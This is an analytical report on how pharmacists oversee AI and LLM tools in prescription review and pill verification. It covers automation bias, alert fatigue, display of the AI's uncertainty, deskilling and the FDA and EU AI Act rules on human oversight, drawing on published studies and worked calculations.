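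The pharmacists scored 46% alone and 61% with the LLM. The LLM alone had scored 51% when the researchers were choosing a model. The order is the same as in Shanghai, with the team scoring highest, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). If the three ways of working were equally good, gaps at least this large would still appear in more than a third of such experiments. Liu and colleagues say Ong's group found a significant benefit with GPT-4, but they may be referring to an earlier version, *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2024), which used GPT-4 and three junior pharmacists.

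Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the LLM alone caught 52% and pharmacists working with it caught 66%. The extra 14 points must have come from the 48% that the LLM missed, so the pharmacists caught at least 29% of its serious misses, and more if they rejected any of its correct findings. This is weak evidence, from six people and 29 serious errors, but it is the most useful result because it bears directly on whether pharmacists can catch what an LLM misses.

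Working together, the pharmacists and the LLM seem to have caught fewer serious errors than they could have. The pharmacists alone caught about 44%. If their misses had been unrelated to the LLM's, and the team had kept every correct finding from either side, it would have caught about 73%. Some errors may have been hard for both, or the pharmacists may have discarded some of the LLM's correct findings.

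The pharmacists did worse on wrong doses with the LLM, falling from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and hospitals, and that the LLM had no specific training on current dosing guidelines. Its output could apparently lead a pharmacist who knew the local dose to change a correct answer.

### How LLMs compare with pharmacists

In written tests, leading LLMs had caught up with pharmacists by 2025. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) gave 27 pharmacists from three Chinese hospitals a two-hour closed-book exam of 100 prescription-review questions and gave LLMs the same questions. On questions with one right answer, the most senior pharmacists averaged 90% and the best model, Grok-4, scored 94%. On the ten questions with several right answers, no group of pharmacists averaged above 24%, while the best model scored 80%. In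 the short-answer part, which required naming the type of error and suggesting what to do, the best model scored 0.43 out of 1 and the most senior pharmacists scored 0.32.

The exam was closed-book and its questions came from training textbooks, so it favoured the side that had memorised more. Pharmacists at work can look things up. Ten exam questions therefore don't show that pharmacists get three-quarters of prescriptions wrong, but the exam does weaken the argument that they should check LLMs because they know more about drugs.

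*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) reached a more cautious conclusion. It tested five LLMs in April 2026 on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, which contained 270 known problems. Kimi found 70% of the problems, DeepSeek 65%, Qwen 57%, Doubao 52% and ChatGPT 45%. The ChatGPT model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old, so its result is little evidence of how well OpenAI's best models would do. The models were best at spotting unsuitable dosage forms and routes, and much worse at spotting drugs that didn't match the diagnosis.

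Huang and colleagues conclude that LLMs cannot replace pharmacists' review. Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because no pharmacist took the test. Finding 70% of the problems in competition cases might be better or worse than an ordinary pharmacist would do. The score also leaves out false alarms, since it counts only known problems.

Kimi's 70% is well below the perfect sensitivity of a small model in Shanghai, but the tasks differed greatly. The Shanghai prescriptions were for ordinary outpatients and had a median of two drugs. The program also put the relevant package inserts into the prompt. Liu and colleagues scored whole prescriptions, so one alert could be enough, whereas Huang and colleagues required the model to name each problem and give the right reason.

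The English study by Normand and colleagues shows how much the choice of score matters. The LLM, gpt-oss-120b, reviewed the coded records of 277 patients, and an expert clinician graded its output. It flagged all 206 patients who needed some action and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71. But it got both the issues and the proposed action fully right for only 130 of the 277 patients (47%).

Of the LLM's 178 failures, 25 were factual errors, such as claiming that a heart drug contained an opioid. The other 153 came from misjudging the patient's situation. One patient took ramipril, for blood pressure, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The LLM called this a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, although its instructions included a warning that such combinations are common. It also recommended that a frail 80-year-old woman restart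 all four heart medicines she had stopped nine months earlier. Pharmacists ought to be good at catching mistakes like these. However, the LLM did not have the doctors' free-text notes, and might make fewer mistakes with them.

This study has the same gap as the Shanghai study, and its reference standard is less reliable because the clinician read the LLM's output before judging each case. The clinician could therefore easily overlook a problem that the LLM had missed. The clinician agreed with the LLM's first verdict 96% of the time, but when Normand and colleagues ran the LLM repeatedly on the same records, they found that its own verdict would have matched the first only about 88% of the time.

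Tests of newer models still turn up errors that a pharmacist could catch. *RxEval* (2026) had 16 LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommend medicines for patients. It describes cases in which these two overlooked an allergy stated in the record, or failed to recognize poor kidney function from laboratory results. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) had models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, which tests transcription rather than clinical review. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each invented about three entries per prescription, and Claude Opus 5 invented nearly four. A pharmacist who checks the transcription against the original prescription can correct invented entries.

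None of these studies paired pharmacists with a leading model of 2026. The two experiments that measured pharmacists and AI working together used a small open model and an old commercial one, so they can't show what pharmacists would add to the best current systems.

### When review lowers accuracy

Suppose that an AI is right on a share a of prescriptions. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, and spoils a share s of its correct results by overriding them. Review raises accuracy only if

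c × (1 − a) > s × a.

A pharmacist's review makes AI more accurate only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. For yes-or-no decisions, more than half of the pharmacist's overrides must therefore be right. Grove and Meehl applied the same arithmetic to clinicians who depart from a formula.

In Shanghai, the LLM was right 93% of the time (a). The pharmacists corrected ten of its 15 errors, so c was two-thirds, and made one of its 198 correct results wrong, so s was about 0.5%. At those rates, they would correct about 467 errors and introduce 47 for every 10,000 prescriptions. If a better LLM were right 99.5% of the time and the pharmacists' rates stayed the same, they would correct 33 of its 50 errors but introduce about 50 among its 9,950 correct results. Their review would leave 17 more errors than the LLM would have made alone. Review breaks even when the LLM errs on one prescription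 in 133, an accuracy of about 99.2%.

The figure of 99.2% is only an illustration, because s is estimated from a single mistaken override. Both rates would also change as the AI improved. Its remaining errors might be subtle ones that pharmacists also miss, which would lower c. Pharmacists might also learn to trust the AI and override it less, which would lower s but probably c as well. The formula also counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who stops 33 poisonings but introduces 50 needless phone calls lowers accuracy, even though the review saves lives.

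Evidence from other fields suggests that human review can make AI less accurate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Teams did better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, as a clinical check does. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case in which people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

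In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. This produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI teams beat humans alone by about half a standard deviation, but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by about a third of a standard deviation. The second figure is based on only 171 of the comparisons, because most experimenters never scored the AI alone.

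The results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one task. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because researchers measure them against the higher of two scores, which tends to be inflated by chance.

Trials with doctors are closer to pharmacy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, the latest from 2026. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other two, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

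The Shanghai result is an exception to the general pattern, since the LLM was better than the pharmacists and the team still beat both. It fits another of the 2026 findings, that teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. In Shanghai, the LLM searched for problems and the pharmacists decided which of its alerts to believe. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the finding about divided tasks is exploratory and doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

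To estimate c and s for its own pharmacists and software, a hospital would need senior pharmacists to re-examine a sample of prescriptions without seeing what the software or the first pharmacist had decided. The sample would have to include prescriptions that the software had passed, because a hospital that audits only its alerts cannot find out how many problems its software misses. Liu and colleagues recommend regular audits of passed prescriptions.

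## Over-reliance on automated advice and what reduces it

Automation bias can lead pharmacists to make errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to notice a problem that the software did not flag. Withholding a safe medicine because of a false alarm is an error of commission. The Shanghai pharmacists made errors of this kind when they accepted a third of the LLM's false alarms. They had no opportunity to make errors of omission, because the LLM flagged every real problem.

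The opposite fault is to dismiss correct advice. Some people lose faith in a program after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Others see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop reading them properly, which is known as alert fatigue.

A remedy for over-reliance can make under-reliance worse. If pharmacists learn to doubt the software, they may catch more of its errors but also reject more of its good advice, so an experiment that measures only one of these effects can be misleading.

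### When the software misses a problem

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured how often 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees missed dangerous medicines and followed false alerts. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The students missed 49% of the dangerous medicines without any alerts and 8% with correct alerts. When the software flagged a safe medicine and gave no alert for the dangerous one, they missed 78% of the dangerous medicines and left out the safe medicine 64% of the time.

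Faulty software was worse than no software, even though the researchers had told the students to double-check every alert and had given them a drug reference for this. The percentages are a poor guide to pharmacy practice because students have less experience than pharmacists and the software was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. But the experiment included a condition without software, which many later trials lack, so it could show that the missing alerts made the students less vigilant than they would have been without it.

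### Alert fatigue

Clinicians override most alerts about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of clinicians in general and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. Figures for pharmacists alone are scarcer. *Hospital Pharmacists' Perceptions and Decision-Making Related to Drug-Drug Interactions* cites older research that puts the rate as high as 71.9% in daily practice.

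A high override rate does not show that anyone is at fault. If 20 of every 100 alerts point to a real problem, a pharmacist who overrides only the 80 false alarms makes no mistakes, while one who overrides 80 alerts at random dismisses about 16 real problems. Both have an override rate of 80%. The important measure is the share of overrides that were inappropriate, which O'Sullivan and colleagues report ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. The reasons clinicians enter don't help much in judging whether an override was appropriate, since a common one is "Will monitor".

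Pharmacists often complain that medication alerts do not fit the patient. Omoto, Inagaki and colleagues surveyed pharmacists at 65 hospitals in Iwate, Japan, for *Implementation of medication alert systems and pharmacist satisfaction* (2026). According to Drug Topics' *Effective Medication Alert Systems Require Optimization for Improvement* (2026), the median satisfaction score was 5 for alerts about drugs that patients must not take together, but 2.5 for allergy alerts and 2 for alerts about drugs that are unsafe with a particular disease. The pharmacists blamed excessive alerts, results that conflicted with their clinical judgment, and poor links between the hospital's computer systems. Alerts about drugs that a patient has tolerated for years are a typical complaint, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding them can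 become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm.

Hospitals can reduce interruptions by ranking alerts, but low-ranked alerts may then have almost no effect. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, at one specialist hospital, 97% of mandatory alerts led to the interception of a prescription, compared with 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. The hospital had downgraded alerts about mismatches between drug and diagnosis to reminders, so more of those prescriptions went through. In Shanghai, such mismatches accounted for 51 of the 62 faulty prescriptions. If most of them are paperwork errors, the downgrade is sensible, but hospitals should not count reminders as a safeguard when people ignore 99% of them.

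Alert fatigue and automation bias can affect the same person. A pharmacist who dismisses dozens of interaction alerts a day may still assume that a prescription with no alert is safe.

### Thirty pharmacists and a pill-checking AI

The most detailed experiment with pharmacists concerns product verification. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 American pharmacists to compare photographs of filled vials with a reference image of the right medicine, and to accept or reject each fill. Every pharmacist did 100 checks without AI and 100 with it, and the researchers randomised which came first. In both sets, 24 of the 100 vials contained the wrong pills.

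Fifteen of the pharmacists saw only a panel of ticks and crosses showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. The other 15 saw the same panel and a chart of the AI's uncertainty. To produce the chart, the researchers ran the neural network 50 times on each photograph, randomly switching off some of its internal connections each time. Each run gave a slightly different probability that the pills were correct. The chart had a single tall peak if the 50 probabilities clustered together, which meant that the AI was confident, and a flat spread if it was uncertain.

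The AI normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. At that rate a pharmacist would have seen only one or two mistakes in 100 checks, so Lester and colleagues lowered its accuracy to 79% by choosing more of the photographs it had got wrong. The AI's advice to accept or reject was right slightly more often, in 82 of 100 checks, because it misidentified three of the wrong pills but still rejected them.

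The table gives the share of correct decisions, with the number of checks of each type that a pharmacist did with AI.

| | No AI | Plain advice | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI rejects (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI approves (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI approves (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI rejects (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
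| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Both versions of the AI improved the pharmacists' overall accuracy, even though the advice was wrong almost a fifth of the time. Correct warnings helped most. Working alone, the pharmacists accepted nearly one in five wrong vials, but with a correct warning they accepted fewer than one in ten.

The second row, which covers wrong pills that the AI approved, matters most for the argument that pharmacists are a safeguard. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against this bad advice, but the evidence is very limited. Each pharmacist saw only two such vials, so each group made 30 of these decisions. The pharmacists with plain advice rejected the wrong pills 23 times, and those who saw the uncertainty chart did so 25 times. At the unaided rate of 81.2%, each group would have rejected about 24. These results are compatible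 with the AI's approval having no effect on pharmacists, and also with it having a fairly large one.

The pharmacists all saw the same two vials, so the result may also depend on how closely those pills resembled the right ones. The checks without AI used other photographs, so nobody knows how often the pharmacists would have caught these two errors on their own.

The evidence of automation bias is stronger for false alarms, where each group made 240 decisions. Pharmacists accepted 94.6% of correct pills without AI, 81.2% when plain advice wrongly rejected them, and 86.2% when they could also see the AI's uncertainty. Part of the drop could be due to the photographs, since pills that confuse the AI may be harder for people too. They still resisted the bad advice more than four times out of five, much more often than Lyell's students did.

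### Where the pharmacists looked

Pharmacists might accept the wrong pills because they didn't look properly, or because they looked carefully but still misjudged them. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used webcams to track the eye movements of the same 30 pharmacists during the experiment.

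The AI changed where the pharmacists looked. Between 19% and 26% of their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, were on the AI's displays. In about 42% of the checks with AI, they looked at the ticks and crosses first. They still looked at the photograph of the filled vial for a median of 0.80 seconds with plain advice, the same as without AI, and 0.92 seconds with the uncertainty chart. When the advice was wrong, they spent longer on the photograph, 1.30 seconds instead of 0.81, so they often seem to have noticed that something did not fit.

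Tsai and colleagues found that pharmacists looked at the pills for as long with plain advice as without any AI. This gives little support to their suggestion that the shorter looking times with plain advice may reflect over-reliance. If the advice misled pharmacists, it probably affected how they interpreted what they saw. Lyell and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the same pattern, in which people followed faulty automation after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. A pharmacy's record that someone opened the image therefore doesn't establish that they made an independent check.

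Tsai and colleagues found that the uncertainty chart made pharmacists look at the pills for longer, while Lester and colleagues found that it made their decisions faster. These findings can both be true because decision time also includes looking elsewhere and thinking. Depending on the type of check, decisions took an average of 4.8 to 7.6 seconds with the chart and 5.1 to 9.3 seconds with plain advice. However, different people used each type of advice, and those who saw the chart were about seven years younger on average, which might explain some of their speed.

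### Ten thousand fills

A pharmacy would soon stop using an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time. To estimate the effect of a more accurate one, suppose that a pharmacy fills 10,000 prescriptions and puts the wrong pills in 150 of them, which is the 1.5% dispensing error rate that Lester and colleagues cite from a review of American community pharmacies. Suppose also that the AI correctly identifies 98.46% of the wrong fills and the same share of the right ones, and that pharmacists behave as they did in the experiment.

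The AI then warns about 148 of the wrong fills and approves the other two. Pharmacists without AI accept 18.8% of the 150, which is about 28. With plain advice, the number of errors that pass is

147.7 × 0.082 + 2.3 × 0.233 = 12.6,

or about 13. With uncertainty shown, it is

147.7 × 0.039 + 2.3 × 0.167 = 6.1.

The same method gives the number of right fills that pharmacists needlessly reject.

| Per 10,000 fills | No AI | Plain advice | Uncertainty shown | AI's advice always followed |
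|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fills accepted | 28 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Right fills rejected | 532 | 106 | 593 | 152 |

When the AI is this accurate, most of the remaining errors come from pharmacists who override its correct warnings. With plain advice, 13 wrong fills pass, and the AI had rejected about 12 of them. When the advice shows the AI's uncertainty, six pass, and the AI had rejected nearly all of them. If a pharmacy set aside every vial the AI rejected, only two wrong fills would pass.

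Compared with plain advice, the uncertainty chart stops six or seven more wrong fills but leads to 487 more needless rejections, or roughly 75 for each error prevented. Each needless rejection means that someone has to check or refill a vial that was ready. The extra work is worthwhile if the vial might contain the wrong strength of an opioid, but perhaps not if the two drugs it might contain are both harmless vitamins.

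Pharmacists might behave differently in a real pharmacy, where AI errors are much rarer. One in 31 of the AI's approvals was wrong in the experiment, compared with about one in 4,200 in the example. An average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, so at that rate its staff would encounter a wrongly approved vial every three or four weeks, after thousands of correct approvals. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on automation when it is highly accurate, which leaves them less able to notice its failures. The participants in the experiment also knew they were looking for errors, and no customers interrupted them with questions.

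Pharmacists' acceptance of the AI's wrong approvals probably affects the total number of errors less than it seems to. Even if they accepted every wrong vial that the AI approved, the number of errors that pass with plain advice would rise only from about 13 to 14. Their response to warnings has a much larger effect and is harder to predict. About half of the AI's 300 warnings in the example would be false alarms, compared with 16 out of 38 in the experiment, so pharmacists would have about as much reason to doubt each one. But they would see three warnings in every 100 checks instead of 38, and might take a rare warning more seriously.

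The example also depends on the 98.46% figure, which comes from photographs that a robot took at one mail-order pharmacy. The AI might do worse with another pharmacy's camera or with drugs it has not seen. However, it approves a wrong fill only if it mistakes the pills for the prescribed drug, so it will often correctly reject a wrong fill even when it misidentifies the pills.

### Showing how uncertain the AI is

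Lester and colleagues think that the chart showing the AI's uncertainty made pharmacists more cautious in general, and so more likely to reject a vial whatever the AI advised, rather than helping them judge when to trust it. That explanation fits the vials that the AI approved, where pharmacists who saw the chart rejected more of the right pills and perhaps more of the wrong ones. It does not fit the vials that the AI rejected, where they accepted more of the right pills and rejected more of the wrong ones. For those vials, the chart seems to have helped them tell right pills from wrong ones.

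A chart of this kind shows how much the AI's own predictions vary, so it cannot reveal an error that the AI makes confidently every time. Redesigning the display would not fix this.

One way to rate an LLM's advice is to use other LLMs. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice in three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for its advice on each case. Each rating was the average from three LLMs of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

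This result is encouraging, and a pharmacy could copy the method by having a different model check each recommendation. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which one helped. The average score also combines flawed and sound cases, so it could hide some loss of trust in good advice. Different LLMs may make the same mistake, for instance if they were trained on the same outdated dosing table, and a green light would then make the error more convincing.

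### Giving advice after the pharmacist decides

If pharmacists commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, the advice can't influence their first look. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, tried this with 50 American pharmacists and the same pill-checking task. Each pharmacist did 100 checks without AI, 100 with the advice visible from the start, and 100 in which the message "The AI disagrees. Confirm or change your response." appeared only if the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's decision.

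The paper reports how much the pharmacists trusted the AI, which they rated from 0 to 100 after every check with it, but not whether their decisions were more accurate. Trust changed by about 3 points after the AI was right and by about 16 after it was wrong, so one error could cancel the effect of several correct answers. These changes shrank as the pharmacists gained experience with the system. Trust also moved by about 16 points on average when the AI intervened to disagree with a pharmacist's decision, 6 when the advice was visible from the start, and 3 when the AI agreed and stayed in the background.

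Kim and colleagues emphasise that pharmacists lost the most trust when the AI wrongly challenged their correct decision to accept a fill. Trust fell by 18 points, compared with 16 when they had seen the same bad advice from the start. However, the numbers of decisions in the paper do not match its design. The design has 50 pharmacists each checking 16 vials where the AI rejects the right pills, which should give about 800 decisions, but the paper lists 76 with early advice and 90 with late advice. It lists about 800 for wrong pills that the AI approved, where the design implies 250. The paper may have swapped the labels for these two kinds of error. If so, trust fell less after a false challenge (9 points) than after bad advice from the start (13 points), and the recommendation to be wary of such challenges would lose much of its support.

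The 10,000 fills give another reason to expect trouble with late advice. Of the fills that the AI rejects, pharmacists working alone accept about 28 of the 148 wrong ones and 144 of the 152 right ones. If the AI then challenges all of these decisions, only 28 of its 172 challenges are correct, or about one in six. If everyone saw the warnings from the start, about half would be right, because they would include the errors that pharmacists can catch unaided. A pharmacist who finds that five out of six challenges are mistaken may soon confirm the original decision without looking again. By contrast, the AI would also challenge about 524 needless rejections, and all of those challenges would be correct.

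Evidence on accuracy comes mainly from other professions, and it is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when advice came after their own decision, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse because they rarely changed their minds. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in 70 American doctors who used a customised GPT-4 to diagnose written cases. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, although the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

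An AI also gives a less independent second opinion if it can see the first one. In a sample of cases from this trial, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI anchored on the doctor's answer. A pharmacy that wants an LLM to check its pharmacists should therefore keep their conclusions out of the prompt.

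### Training and experience

Professional bodies often recommend training, but the evidence that it prevents automation bias is weak. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three.

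The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the gap in those cases would be about 28 points.

Doctors in the trial were still misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. It may also exaggerate the harm from bad advice. The comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases, so part of the gap between the groups is the benefit of good advice. To separate that benefit from the harm done by the errors, the trial would have needed a group without AI, like the one in Lyell's experiment.

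In 2017, Lyell and colleagues looked at earlier remedies for automation bias, mostly from aviation and process control, and found little success. Researchers had tried teaching people about the bias, prompting them to verify the automation, and letting them experience its failures during training. People who learn that software can be wrong still don't know which of its outputs are wrong, and a pharmacist may not have time to check them all.

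Experience might offer some protection against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. When later suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% of the mammograms correctly, down from 80% with correct suggestions. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

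Experience may not work in the same way for pharmacists. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist Trust in AI Varies by Age and Training* (2026) describes a survey of 99 pharmacists in which those with more than 21 years' experience were the most willing to trust automated technology. An experienced pharmacist may trust the software in general and still be good at spotting its errors, but the survey is a reason not to assume that senior pharmacists will be sceptical.

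Of these remedies, showing the AI's uncertainty has the best evidence from pharmacists, though that evidence mostly concerns warnings that were correct. Nobody has yet shown that training or late advice helps pharmacists catch an AI's mistakes.

### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects decisions people make while using the software, but long use might also weaken their ability to decide without it. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) describes deskilling in medicine as the gradual erosion of independent clinical reasoning. According to *Ontological deskilling*, the usual explanation is lack of practice. Clinicians who delegate a task to software get fewer chances to repeat it and learn from their mistakes, and their work shifts from doing the task to supervising it.

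Pharmacists in Shanghai mostly judged the LLM's alerts, which could have this effect. A pharmacist who worked like this for five years would get plenty of practice at recognising false alarms but very little at finding problems the LLM had missed, which a safeguard must be able to do. Newly qualified pharmacists might never learn that skill.

The evidence on deskilling among pharmacists is mostly indirect. The visits in Lester's experiment lasted about an hour, so they could not show what happens after months of use. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* reports that several studies warn of deskilling, and that clinicians, including pharmacists, tend not to question diagnostic results from algorithms. But clinicians who don't question a result may still have the skill to do so. A pharmacist who accepts an LLM's mistaken assessment because 200 prescriptions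 are waiting might easily find the error when working without the LLM.

To measure a loss of skill, researchers have to test people without the software, before they start using it and again later. In a 2025 colonoscopy study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues made this comparison for experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

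The comparison is closest for product verification, since both tasks involve looking for small visual differences. A clinical check draws on knowledge that pharmacists also use when they counsel patients or talk to prescribers, so that skill may fade more slowly. Losing it would also be more serious, because the professional bodies expect pharmacists to correct the software every day in clinical checks. In product verification, a pharmacist who has become worse at recognising pills does little harm as long as an accurate AI is checking them. If the system failed after the pharmacist's unaided rate of catching wrong pills had fallen from 81% to 70%, 45 of the 150 wrong fills would pass instead of 28.

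Pharmacies could help pharmacists stay practiced at reviewing prescriptions unaided by having each one review a small sample every month before seeing the software's output. If a senior colleague then settled any disagreements between the pharmacist and the software, the pharmacy could also see whether the pharmacist's unaided accuracy was falling.

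## When software blocks or decides

A pharmacist who can still find errors unaided protects patients only if the job provides enough information to see that the software is wrong, enough time to look, and the authority to do something else. If any of these is missing, the other two may be useless. For example, a pharmacist may know that an insurer's program has wrongly rejected a claim and have time to dispute it, but be unable to make the insurer pay.

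### Enough information to disagree

In the United States, software that lets clinicians check its reasons can escape regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software for health professionals. FDA's latest guidance on the exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria:

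1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a drug's label.
3. It supports health professionals with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, and does not replace or direct their judgment.
4. It enables them to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

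The FDA counts pharmacists as health professionals. Its examples for the first three criteria include interaction warnings and a notice that a patient with asthma should not take a certain kind of beta blocker. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and any missing inputs.

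The fourth criterion helps pharmacists reject bad advice much more than it helps them notice a missing warning. If a program recommended a gabapentin dose for the man with shingles and displayed "weight: 76 kg", a pharmacist looking at a thin man could see that the weight was wrong. But in the actual case the program raised no alert, so it had no recommendation to explain.

FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. According to the National Law Review, FDA has added that it will consider both time pressure and the level of automation. However, FDA seems to mean decisions that are urgent in themselves. A repeat prescription for a blood pressure drug is not urgent, so software that checks it might meet the criterion even if the pharmacist has ten seconds to read the screen. The criterion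 also concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. FDA suggests usability testing in some cases, but the exclusion does not depend on whether pharmacists actually review the reasons.

FDA has also become more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation, such as one particular antibiotic. It does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects January's changes to let more products reach the market without FDA's prior review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026). If so, more will depend on the pharmacist's own review.

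In the US, a program may escape regulation because professionals can review its reasons, while the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk programs, including AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and can interpret, disregard or override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

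These duties cover authority as well as information, but they set no minimum time for a review. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in such products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028.

### Where the saved time goes

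The average American community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, which leaves little time for careful review. If it is open 60 hours a week with one pharmacist on duty, the pharmacist has just under three minutes for each. The pharmacists in Shanghai, who had no customers to serve, took 2.33 minutes for an unaided clinical check. At that speed, the American pharmacist would have 38 seconds left for product verification, counselling and phone calls. Many repeat prescriptions take less time, but others take much more.

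With the LLM's help, the Shanghai pharmacists needed only 1.12 minutes. The same saving would free about 24 hours a week in the American pharmacy. The pharmacist could spend that time calling prescribers or reading prescriptions that the software had passed, or the owner could raise the target. If the pharmacist spent as many hours on clinical checks as before, the pharmacy could handle about 2,530 prescriptions a week, leaving 18 seconds per prescription for all other work.

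The higher target could cancel much of the benefit of better checking software. Suppose that one prescription in ten has a problem that takes a five-minute call to resolve. The calls would take about ten hours a week at the old volume and 21 at the new one, and in both cases the pharmacist has about 13 hours for everything except clinical checks. At the new volume, the software might find nearly every problem while the pharmacist had time to resolve only some of them.

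Some developers expect AI to increase the number of patients per clinician. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the American company Doctronic, wants AI to take over routine medical tasks so that doctors can manage thousands more patients. The Pharmaceutical Journal's editorial *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies* (2026) addresses the worry that AI will be used this way. Heavy workloads already weaken reviews without AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), American primary care practices often put repeat prescription requests in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little individual review of recent test results. The Office acknowledges that precise national data on the depth of these reviews are limited.

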